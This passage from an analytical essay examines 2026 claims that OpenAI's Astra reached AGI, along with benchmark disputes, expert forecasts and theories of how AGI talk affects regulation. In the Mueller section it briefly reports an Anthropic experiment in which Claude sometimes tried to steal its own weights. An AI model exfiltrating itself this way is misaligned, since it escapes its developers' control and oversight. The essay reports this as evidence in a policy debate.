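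Company-reported scores need more care than the foundation's. TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI changed five figures on Astra's launch page after publishing it. Astra's rate of hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A rival's mathematics score fell by almost ten points and then regained half of that. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points, and Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more critical and described re-running tests until the number improves as "benchmaxxing".

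Other tests suggested that Astra was a smaller advance. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own evaluations, gave it the same score as its predecessor on the general index in use at launch, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The firm replaced that edition with a harder one the day after launch. People can choose benchmarks that support either the claim that AGI has arrived or the claim that it hasn't.

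### Comparing Astra with explicit definitions

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, tried to avoid choosing a single test. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after Astra's launch, first notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It then compares Astra's known results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation.

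Proposed tests for artificial general intelligence vary widely. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs that people do for pay. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires it to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Other tests cover learning video games, controlling robots, driving and making scientific discoveries. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. A major strength of their test is that they set the threshold in advance.

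Many of these tests have no Astra result, and the society notes that nobody has directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions. The table lists "Prior GPT evidence" for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a system must produce something its designers cannot explain. Evidence about an earlier model is a reasonable guide to conversation, where a successor is unlikely to be worse, but it doesn't show whether Astra could make coffee.

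The available results are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AutomationBench score doesn't measure the share of a job that Astra can do. Even so, results this uneven are hard to reconcile with definitions of AGI that require competence at nearly all tasks, though they easily fit definitions that require only breadth.

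The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and some readers took it as support for the claim about Astra. OpenAI said a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The proof was still awaiting independent scrutiny. A claim that "AI" in general had reached AGI could draw on both systems, but Brockman's claim was about "this model".

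*A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 paper that measured GPT-4 and GPT-5 against a well-educated adult, offers a stricter procedure than a list of proposals. It sets the standard first, tests separate mental abilities and reports where a system falls short, so people who disagree with its verdict can argue about a particular ability. Its verdict on GPT-5 doesn't apply to Astra, which came out a year later, so someone would have to test Astra separately.

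### The exchange in *Nature*

Four San Diego academics, Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that AI had reached human-level intelligence, based on what systems can do. They did not expect machines to be closer to perfect than people are. Their critics say they relied heavily on benchmarks and treated success in the Turing test as evidence of AGI.

The argument about perfection is a good reply to people who post a chatbot's silliest mistake as proof that it has no intelligence. But it doesn't show that any particular system is general. For that, one would need reason to think that the system's failures are like the gaps in one person's education, rather than the lack of something nearly every person has.

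Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and, at greater length, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say the essay's argument works only by changing the meaning of AGI. Early writers used the term for robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and did not consider success on a fixed set of tasks enough. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a well-known formal version of this idea in 2007, defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments.

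Critics say benchmarks are easy to game. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman reportedly "passed" a Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. Companies now train models on material that closely resembles the tests. In medicine, one study found that models still answered correctly after researchers removed key information, which suggests the models weren't using it. The study also found that the models became unstable after small changes.

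This is a strong objection to relying on the Turing test. It has less force against ARC-AGI-3, where the games are unfamiliar and the scored ones unpublished. The reply answered an essay from early 2026, before Astra existed, and its statement that current systems struggle with novelty and long chains of reasoning now needs qualifying. Astra handled novelty very well, though in small worlds whose rules never change. Its results also lend support to the critics' claim that models depend heavily on human scaffolding, since its scores with two different harnesses were 37 points apart.

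The economic part of the reply is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns from it. Acemoglu's number is a forecast, so it can't be evidence of what systems can do today. Firms also take years to reorganise around a new technology, so productivity statistics would look much the same for some time even if a machine able to do any office job appeared tomorrow.

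Their deepest objection is that behaviour alone can't reveal intelligence. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the birds succeeded even with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. But Legg and Hutter's definition, which the reply presents as the original standard, is based on what an agent achieves, so a system that met its goals in every environment would qualify however it worked internally.

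Their best example doesn't depend on the deep objection, because it shows a difference in behaviour that a well-designed test would detect. Researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to answer with confidence. Artificial Analysis has measured something similar. According to TNW, the hallucination rate on the firm's knowledge benchmark fell from 92% for the previous model to 51% for Astra, a large improvement that still leaves a lot of false confidence.

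The essay showed that the usual reasons for refusing to call a system AGI are often bad, and the reply showed the same about the usual reasons for using the term. The two sides could make progress on reliability, because both would have to accept a measurement of how often a system recognizes that it doesn't know an answer.

### Surveys and forecasts

Salvaggio's article *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) is based on a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Because the question was about a method rather than a date, a researcher who expected somebody to invent a better method by 2028 would have given the same answer as one who expected AGI in 2100. Hassabis agrees with the majority that something is missing, yet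 he expects AGI within about ten years. The survey supports claims like LeCun's that current AI is far from AGI, but it leaves the timing open. It also dates from early 2025, and it is debatable whether Astra is a scaled-up version of the approaches respondents had in mind.

For dates, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is much more informative. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard is very demanding, because a system better than almost every lawyer,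 programmer and accountant would still fail it if it were a mediocre architect.

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year they expected this if it happened. Experts' median answers were 80% and 2050, and superforecasters' were 80% and 2047.

The experts' median forecast gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065, assuming it arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Someone who holds both median views would therefore put the overall chance of AGI at 20% before 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% before 2050 and 60% before 2065. That chance passes 50% only after 2050, but 20% within thirteen years is still a lot for something that would outperform nearly every office professional.

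On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the dates are much earlier. In late July 2026, its median forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The site's forecasters choose which questions to answer, so they aren't a sample of experts. Its questions also use lists of specific feats as criteria, not a comparison with every profession.

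Differences in definition account for a good part of such gaps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, largely drafted by language models and then checked and revised by human researchers. It cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do their jobs, so considered views about the economy are unlikely to explain all 69 years between the two dates. The framing of a question could also move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stayed the same.

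Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. They also found that estimates from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power were moving earlier. In the large survey, the median estimate of when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two editions a year apart.

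Such revisions suggest that experts had underestimated the pace of progress, but they are changes of opinion rather than observed results. Few long-range forecasts of AGI have reached their target dates, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Experts did poorly on at least one shorter-range forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and while it was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to what the median expert had predicted for the end of the year.

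The panel underestimated progress on METR's tasks, but that doesn't show by how much it misjudged AGI, because METR measures software work with clear success criteria and the panel's definition of AGI covers every non-physical profession. The underestimate is still a reason to think the 2050 date may move earlier, and the panel gave its answers four months before Astra came out.

The company forecasts are harder to check than those of a panel that commits to a definition and a distribution of years. Amodei hedged his estimate of 2026, so he can't be proved wrong when that year ends, and Altman gave no date when he claimed to know how to build AGI.

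### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Under the original terms of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, a declaration of AGI would have had legal consequences whether or not anybody outside agreed with it. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only the technology that came before. OpenAI therefore had the right to make a declaration from which it stood to gain, and Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

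The October 2025 agreement kept the trigger but gave the final decision to the expert panel instead of OpenAI. This dealt with the conflict of interest but left open which standard the panel should use. A panel meeting in September 2026 would have had a near-perfect score on one harness, a middling score on the other, and a foundation that refused to treat either as proof. It would almost certainly have rejected a claim of AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but it might have accepted one if it required only broad competence and a capacity to learn. A large stream of payments would have depended on which standard it chose.

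No panel had to make that choice, because the April 2026 amendment made the payments independent of AGI. A remark like Brockman's at the Astra briefing would have interested Microsoft's lawyers while the clause was in force, but he made it after the amendment, when it had no effect on what either company owed the other.

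## The arguments that AGI claims serve those who resist regulation, and the replies

Now that the contract clause is gone, claims about AGI work by persuasion. Critics of the AI industry have described several ways these claims could persuade lawmakers to leave companies alone. Other critics, just as sceptical about AGI, think these claims lead to too many rules instead.

### Promised benefits that outweigh any present cost

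The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", meaning that the goal is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over anything else a government might want. Its main example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of AI. He argued that people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it and the world needs more data centres.

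Schmidt's reasoning has three premises: AGI would solve a problem that people can't, the solution would outweigh any harm done in reaching it, and restrictions on AI companies would delay or prevent AGI. If all three hold, lawmakers should leave the companies alone.

AI Now disputes the first premise. It says that people who offered technical fixes in the past at least had to explain how the technology would solve the problem, whereas promoters of AGI skip that step. Dealing with climate change also takes political will, international cooperation and money to rehouse people, which greater intelligence doesn't supply. This is a good objection to Schmidt's example, but it is weaker for a problem like drug discovery, where lack of knowledge is a large part of the obstacle.

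The third premise needs more support than it usually gets. If AGI would be worth V to society, and a rule would lower the chance of getting it by d, the rule's expected cost is d × V. Describing how wonderful AGI will be supports a large V but gives no evidence about d. Defenders can answer that even a tiny d makes a rule costly when V is large enough. At a value of $100 trillion, a rule that lowers the chance of AGI by one in a million costs $100 million. But the same arithmetic applies to harms. If AGI could cause a disaster of equal size, a rule that lowered the chance of that disaster by one in a million would be worth $100 million. The size of the stakes therefore favours neither side without an estimate of what a particular rule would do.

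This kind of argument doesn't depend on AGI. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", as Belsunces Gonçalves quotes him. His examples were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, which systems much narrower than AGI might reduce. Claims about AGI can be less specific. A regulator can check whether driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, but nobody can check what AGI will do about the climate.

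Hanna and Bender (2025) go further than AI Now in *The Myth of AGI*, writing that promises of AGI "help motivate" limits on regulation. They cite as an example the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed. This is a claim about legislators' motives, but they name no legislator who gave AGI as a reason.

If the theory is right, opponents of a rule will often cite AGI's future benefits without saying how it would produce them, and people who expect those benefits will tolerate more pollution or job loss from AI than people who don't.

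### Near enough to hurry, too far off to check

Ordinary hype makes investors hurry because the opportunity will soon pass, and they are disappointed if the product fails. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises that have no deadline because they concern an undefined future. On this account, promoters present AGI as both near and distant. They use its nearness to justify swift investment and light regulation, and its distance protects them from having to show results. A lawmaker who accepts both ideas will think that a rule would get in the way and that there is nothing yet to inspect.

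Sam Altman's statements are the paper's best evidence. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean anything from five and a half years (two thousand days) to nearly fourteen (five thousand). He has said that after AGI the world "mostly goes on in mostly the same way", while assuring investors of large returns once the technology is complete.

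Most of the other contradictions in the paper are between statements by different people. If Amodei says 2026 and Hassabis says 2030, the industry's message is confused, but neither man is being evasive. For deep hype to be a strategy, the same speaker or company would have to switch between near and distant dates to suit the occasion.

The claims of 2026 also pose a problem for the theory. Brockman and Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, which is easier to check than a prediction about the distant future because anyone can examine a system that exists. Belsunces Gonçalves could reply that the predicted goal moved, because executives had begun to talk about superintelligence instead. That is a fair description, but it makes the theory hard to refute. The paper also treats both hopes and fears about AGI as contributing to deep hype, and if near and far dates both count in the theory's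 favour too, no statement about AGI could count against it.

A better test would compare the dates of AGI forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. The paper says that shifts in forecasts often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure, but it doesn't make this comparison. A researcher could also check whether companies shorten their timelines when a bill is pending and lengthen them when someone asks for results.

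### The fear of losing the lead

Many opponents of AI regulation say that rules would let China take the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and summarises it as "win first, tidy up later". It assumes that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that rules greatly slow developers, and that a country that races ahead without safeguards ends up safer.

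Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead may be gone before anyone can use it. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about what they will be liable for. And unregulated AI could give adversaries better tools for disinformation and give small groups the means to make biological weapons.

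AGI changes this dispute because it can make a short lead valuable. A two-month lead is worth almost nothing if AGI is twenty years away, but it is decisive if AGI is one month away and whoever builds it first stays ahead. The claim that AGI is near therefore supports the argument against regulation, provided that the first to build it would keep the advantage.

Abiri considers three arguments that depend on AGI, one of which is that democracies must build it first so that it carries their values. He replies that an authoritarian state needn't build AGI if it can copy or steal it, and cites the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. The risk of theft is a good reason to require developers to protect their models, but it doesn't show that being first is useless, since a thief gets the system as it was on the day of the theft and may lack the computing power to run it widely.

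Another argument is that researchers can learn to make advanced AI safe only by experimenting on it, so rules that slow development also slow safety research. Abiri answers that researchers with full access to today's models still struggle to stop deception and goal drift, so the obstacle is a lack of theory. He adds that regulation and research can coexist, as they did in biology after the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on containment levels for recombinant DNA experiments and then continued their research. The precedent is persuasive, because a requirement to test a model before release leaves researchers free to experiment on it.

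The hardest argument to answer is that a country with AGI could use it to build better AGI and so extend its lead, while its safety discoveries would spread to everyone, including rivals that had not slowed down. Abiri points to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, where he thinks early rules helped the countries that obeyed them. But the Chemical Weapons Convention also bound rival states, whereas an American statute binds companies in America. Chemical weapons also can't be used to design better versions of themselves, as AGI might be. Someone who expects such self-improvement will also say that the narrowing gap between today's models is a poor guide to future gaps.

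Abiri then uses AGI to argue for regulation. If a dangerous AGI can't be recalled after release, it can be governed only before release, and the closer it is, the less time remains. A legislator who accepts that AGI is near still has to decide whether a race or a loss of control is the greater danger. Abiri adds that precautionary rules have few downsides if AGI never arrives. That holds only if the rules impose little burden, which his opponents deny.

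If the theory is right, opponents will mention AGI and China together, mainly when a bill covers the most capable models. The same argument would be weak against rules on hiring software, because that software does not affect who builds AGI first.

### Attention drawn away from present harms

*AGI Hype*, an essay on an online forum, uses a small table to explain why companies might want lawmakers to worry about AGI. The essay compares how rules on narrow AI (tools for well-defined tasks) and rules on AGI would affect the industry.

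| | Rules aimed at narrow AI | Rules aimed at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Unclear | Unclear |
| AGI doesn't arrive | Bad for the industry | Good for the industry |

If AGI never comes, rules aimed at it leave companies free to profit from ordinary AI, with few laws on copyright, transparency or concentrated power. If AGI does come, current business models probably stop making sense anyway. A company that can't predict which will happen therefore does best by getting lawmakers to focus on AGI.

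This conclusion follows only if the two unclear outcomes are about equally good for the company, and they may not be. In a world with AGI, a licensing law could stop a developer from selling its main product, while a law on narrow AI would leave that product alone. Rules aimed at AGI can also be costly when AGI doesn't arrive, if they apply above a computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act's would. The table also leaves out the outcome many companies would like best, no new rules, and it fits a company that sells narrow tools better than it fits OpenAI.

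The essay also assumes that lawmakers have limited attention, so time spent on AGI leaves less for other issues. Belsunces Gonçalves makes the same assumption, borrowing the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow current ones such as algorithmic bias, environmental damage and lost jobs. Salvaggio says that AGI distracts researchers and policymakers from better-defined goals, and notes that 77% of AI researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI. The survey measured researchers' priorities, not how legislators spend their time.

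A reader of the forum essay questioned whether current harms and AGI compete for attention. The reader argued that most current harms come from mechanisms "similar in kind but not intensity" to those that would make AGI dangerous, so rules designed for the present might also help with AGI. The essayist replied that the risks of AGI might be real, but that it was a mistake to base the attention they get solely on the industry's messages.

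A frightening claim about AGI could also increase the total attention legislators give to AI, by interesting some who had ignored it. Experiments can test whether reading about a future catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. Testing whether talk of AGI distracts legislators from those harms would require tracking hearings and bills to see whether work on present harms falls as talk of AGI rises.

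### Safety work as a reason to wait

A company that warns about powerful AI usually also tests its models and publishes the results. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that such work can itself hold off regulation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who observed in 2003 that people write computer code to reduce the burden of obeying the law. Companies sometimes use code to avoid existing rules, as when one trains on synthetic data to try to escape rules on personal data. Yew and Judge add that technical work can change which rules lawmakers write.

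Evaluations, the tests companies run to find dangerous abilities, are their clearest case of the second kind. Companies develop most of the tests, describe the science as young, and so become the experts whom lawmakers consult. Lawmakers then conclude that binding law would be premature and accept voluntary commitments. In 2024, when California was considering the safety bill SB 1047, Dario Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the field "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year before, OpenAI had suggested that governments help develop "nascent" evaluation practices.

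Amodei's point is reasonable. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast in 2026 that a statute relying on that benchmark would have been out of date within six months. His sentence also leaves room for less prescriptive laws. But he estimated that same year that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and if the technology may be two years away, the argument that it is "too early" can't hold for long.

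One way to tell whether a company is being cautious or stalling is to ask what evidence would be enough for it to support regulation. A company that sincerely thinks the science is too young should be able to describe a mature test, and should accept rules that don't depend on one, such as a duty to report accidents. If it still objects to every bill because the field is young, that reason starts to look like an excuse.

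Yew and Judge distinguish a pretext, which conceals a motive, from a frame, which draws attention to some aspects of a thing and away from others. They don't claim that safety tools are ineffective or that companies are lying. A test can protect the public and still help a company avoid a law. This makes their case easier to prove than an accusation of bad faith, but showing that a tool could help in this way doesn't establish that it changed any bill. Their theory also applies when nobody claims that AGI is near, so cases that fit it are weak evidence about AGI claims.

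### The opposite charge: too much regulation

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that fear of AGI leads to excessive regulation. His article *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2025.

Mueller argues that people who predict AGI will wipe out humanity wrongly assume that a machine could have a general intelligence like a human's, that it would have human goals and an instinct for self-preservation, and that superior powers of calculation would give it control over physical resources and social institutions. In Mueller's view, lawmakers who believe the prediction will write too many rules and centralise control over the digital economy, which stifles innovation and competition.

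His strongest point is about control, because even a system that can outthink everyone needs hardware, money and people who cooperate. People who believe in the danger would answer that companies are already giving AI agents access to accounts and software, so the system may not have to seize much.

Some evidence counts against Mueller on self-preservation. Abiri cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude sometimes tried to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) when it had an easy opportunity. Mueller could reply that the model was imitating human writing and wanted nothing. That may be true, but a successful theft would have the same consequences. Because the setting was artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

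Mueller's doubts about general intelligence affect regulation less than he suggests. A rule against releasing a model that helps people make weapons makes sense even if the model is good at nothing else. A legislature could agree with him about the concept of AGI and still keep many of its rules for frontier developers.

Campaigners who fear AGI ask for rules, as Mueller's theory predicts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to be fatal, replied in *Time* that a pause wasn't enough and that developers should shut everything down. Companies' dislike of such campaigns suggests that AGI claims don't always help them.

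AI Now answers that warnings advertise the technology, because people who hear that AI could end the world conclude that it must be powerful, and that governments then respond with increasingly aggressive export controls to keep AI from China. But export controls are regulations too, and they limit what American companies may sell. AI Now's example therefore supports Mueller's claim that fear of AGI produces rules, although these rules target a rival country and do little for people whom AI harms at home. *AGI Hype* concedes that fear often increases support for strong regulation, but argues that lawmakers then put safety second because they see AGI as a strategic asset. Whether fear makes a legislature cautious or competitive is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by country.

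Mueller and AI Now agree that talk of AGI distracts governments from the immediate risks of particular uses of AI. They could both be right about its effect on law, since a legislature might write too many rules for the largest models and too few for software that screens job applicants.

### Distance claims and arguments that don't mention AGI

People can also resist regulation by calling AGI distant, since that makes rules look premature. But people who think AGI is distant can still support regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Gary Marcus said that "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence", while Altman warned of its dangers. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that both advocated some form of regulation.

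If opponents of regulation can argue either that AGI is near or that it is distant, AGI may add little to their case. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* provides some support for this. The researchers classified 100 articles published around the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of regulatory capture. The most common narratives included claims that "regulation stifles innovation" or amounts to "red tape", neither of which needs AGI. The researchers chose articles around four events, so their counts may not hold for ordinary lobbying, and a complaint about lost innovation can include a promise of AGI. AI Now's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* also describes a swift attack on AI rules as needless bureaucracy. AI Now therefore has to explain what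 claims about AGI add to an attack that was already succeeding without them.

### From benefit to motive

According to several of these theories, companies say AGI is near because they benefit when people believe it. The benefit doesn't establish the motive, because a company that believed AGI was near would also say so.

An executive's claim that AGI is near reveals little about whether the executive believes it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks the executive is equally likely to be a believer or a pretender, and that a pretender would make the claim nine times in ten and a believer eight times in ten. After hearing the claim, the observer should put the chance of pretence at 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, barely above the initial 50%. A statement helps distinguish believers from pretenders only if one group is more likely to make it, for example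 when it harms the speaker's interests. LeCun's doubts about language models while he worked at Meta were therefore better evidence of sincerity than Altman's confidence.

People who profit from AGI claims may also sincerely believe them. Someone who thinks AGI is near is more likely to found a company to build it, so the founders of such companies will tend to be sincere. Interest can shape belief too, but an executive who has talked himself into a convenient forecast isn't lying. The forum essayist writes that it is "impossible to present evidence" on intentions. That is right about public statements, but internal documents can provide such evidence.

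Abiri thinks companies amplify fears of competition to keep their freedom, but he doesn't think this explains why policymakers who sincerely want security agree with them. He suggests the reason is a psychological tendency to see one side's gain as the other's loss, even where both could benefit. If so, the race argument could spread among officials without lobbying.

Inferring motive from benefit would, if done consistently, discredit critics as well. Companies that dislike regulation benefit from Mueller's article, but that is no reason to think he is insincere. A financial interest does justify demanding other evidence. The forum essay recommends reviewing research from across the field, estimating how likely AGI is, and dividing policy effort between near and distant risks accordingly.

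### What each theory predicts

Researchers can compare the theories without determining anyone's motives. The last row gives the baseline prediction, which is that opponents of regulation are just as successful when they don't mention AGI.

| Theory | Texts | Public opinion | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised benefits (AI Now) | Opponents cite what AGI will solve, without saying how | People who expect AGI accept more present harm from AI | Exemptions for developers and data centres |
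| Deep hype (Belsunces Gonçalves) | The same speaker moves AGI nearer or further to suit the audience | People feel urgency but demand no results | Lawmakers postpone rules without setting conditions for returning to them |
| Race for the lead (the view Abiri disputes) | AGI and China appear together, mainly against rules on the largest models | Belief that AGI is near lowers support for domestic rules | Bills on the largest models fail or weaken, and export controls grow |
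| Attention (*AGI Hype*) | Companies discuss future catastrophe and avoid present harms | Warnings about AGI lower concern about present harms | Bills on AGI risks displace bills on copyright, bias and transparency |
| Safety work (Yew and Judge) | Companies cite immature tests as a reason to wait | Trust in company testing lowers demand for binding rules | Voluntary commitments replace duties, or statutes copy company practice |
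| Overregulation (Mueller) | Advocates of strict rules cite extinction | Warnings about AGI raise support for strict rules | Licensing, pauses and central control |
| No role for AGI | Opponents cite innovation, cost and red tape | Belief about AGI hardly changes views on rules | Bills fare the same whether or not anyone mentions AGI |

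## What companies tell lawmakers: studies of hearings, submissions and lobbying

Several of these theories predict what opponents of regulation will tell lawmakers, and researchers have begun to examine what companies have told them. Few of these researchers set out to study AGI. Most of their findings concern AI in general, lobbying positions or rivalry with China, and only a handful of the remarks they quote mention AGI.

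### Six hearings in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the testimony of 21 witnesses at six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. The testimony lasted about 15 hours and covered subjects from general principles for regulation to journalism and election deepfakes. Leach recorded each witness's employer and sorted passages of testimony into themes. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators accepted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies serve the nation's values and interests by building it.

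Altman told senators at the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". This is Leach's best evidence that senators repeat industry's claims without the caveats, though Blumenthal could have picked up the idea from someone else.

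Some of Leach's other examples don't show senators adopting what companies told them, because the senators spoke before the witnesses she quotes. Those witnesses may have been telling senators what they already thought. Leach compares a remark by William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" with Senator Cory Booker's that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle", but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. She also writes that senators took up the link between AI and American values after industry representatives had laid it out. Her example is Senator Chris Coons, who worried at the first hearing that China was building AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party. The two witnesses she quotes on foreign competition and Chinese rules, Dally and the head of the start-up Deep Media, testified at the third and fifth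 hearings.

AGI has a small part in all this. The clearest reference came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who put the value of succeeding at AGI at "at least $14 quadrillion". Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the entire American stock market, and notes that Russell didn't explain the figure at the hearing. The claim is as large and vague as AI Now's theory of promised benefits would predict. But Russell had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, so he wanted to slow AGI's development.

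Blumenthal thought that "superhuman AI" might be only "a couple of years away". He doubted that a pause would happen, because companies were in a gold rush. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability kept Blumenthal and Altman from considering laws that would slow development or limit the companies' power. The passage only partly supports this conclusion, since Blumenthal also complained that the gold rush had "no rules" and too few law enforcers. This suggests that he wanted rules and thought only the pause unrealistic.

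Leach also treats one of Altman's remarks as an appeal to the American dream. Altman asked that new laws not stop innovation by "smaller companies, open source models, researchers that are doing work at a smaller scale". Taken literally, this would exempt OpenAI's smaller rivals but not OpenAI. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", under which the law would govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. This would do more to protect a large developer. Her argument was about innovation and didn't depend on claims about AGI.

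The witnesses were also less uniform than Leach suggests. She describes them as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and in one place counts ten of sixteen, but her own list has 21 names. She places eight in the technology industry alone, three of whom ran small companies and testified about deepfakes, and two professors in both academia and industry, which makes ten of 21, a little under half. Several others had left technology companies, but a former employee who testifies at a hearing on "Insiders' Perspectives" may well be there to criticise the old employer.

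Leach gives representative passages but no counts, so her study can't show how often each belief came up, or whether people from companies voiced it more than the professors did. She also began with theories about hidden power, which would make any reader more likely to notice agreement that suited companies. Still, the study is good evidence that both lawmakers and witnesses expressed these beliefs at the hearings.

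Companies have previously shaped the language of hearings on subjects unrelated to AGI. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who looked at more than fifteen hearings of the Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020 and found that technology executives described privacy as a matter of users' control every time. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer privacy rules, often built industry practices into its own guidance. A similar pattern in hearings on AI therefore doesn't show that claims about AGI gave companies extra influence.

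### Ten thousand answers to the White House

Companies set out their requests more fully in writing. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in its planned AI Action Plan, and later published 10,068 responses. For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the responses closely and used a language model to sort the whole set. The model assigned each response to a type of institution and gave it up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist, safety advocate or national security hawk. It discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else, a group Carvão and colleagues call civil society.

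The companies agreed that America should lead in AI, and most of those that discussed state laws wanted a federal standard to replace them. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while Microsoft and IBM preferred voluntary frameworks and argued that customers won't adopt AI unless they trust it. Meta and IBM wanted developers to be free to publish their models for anyone to download, while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some of these models. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. One of them, True Ventures, called state rules that would make companies assess the effects of their algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Because these positions differed, accusations that "the industry" uses AGI claims against regulation need to specify which companies.

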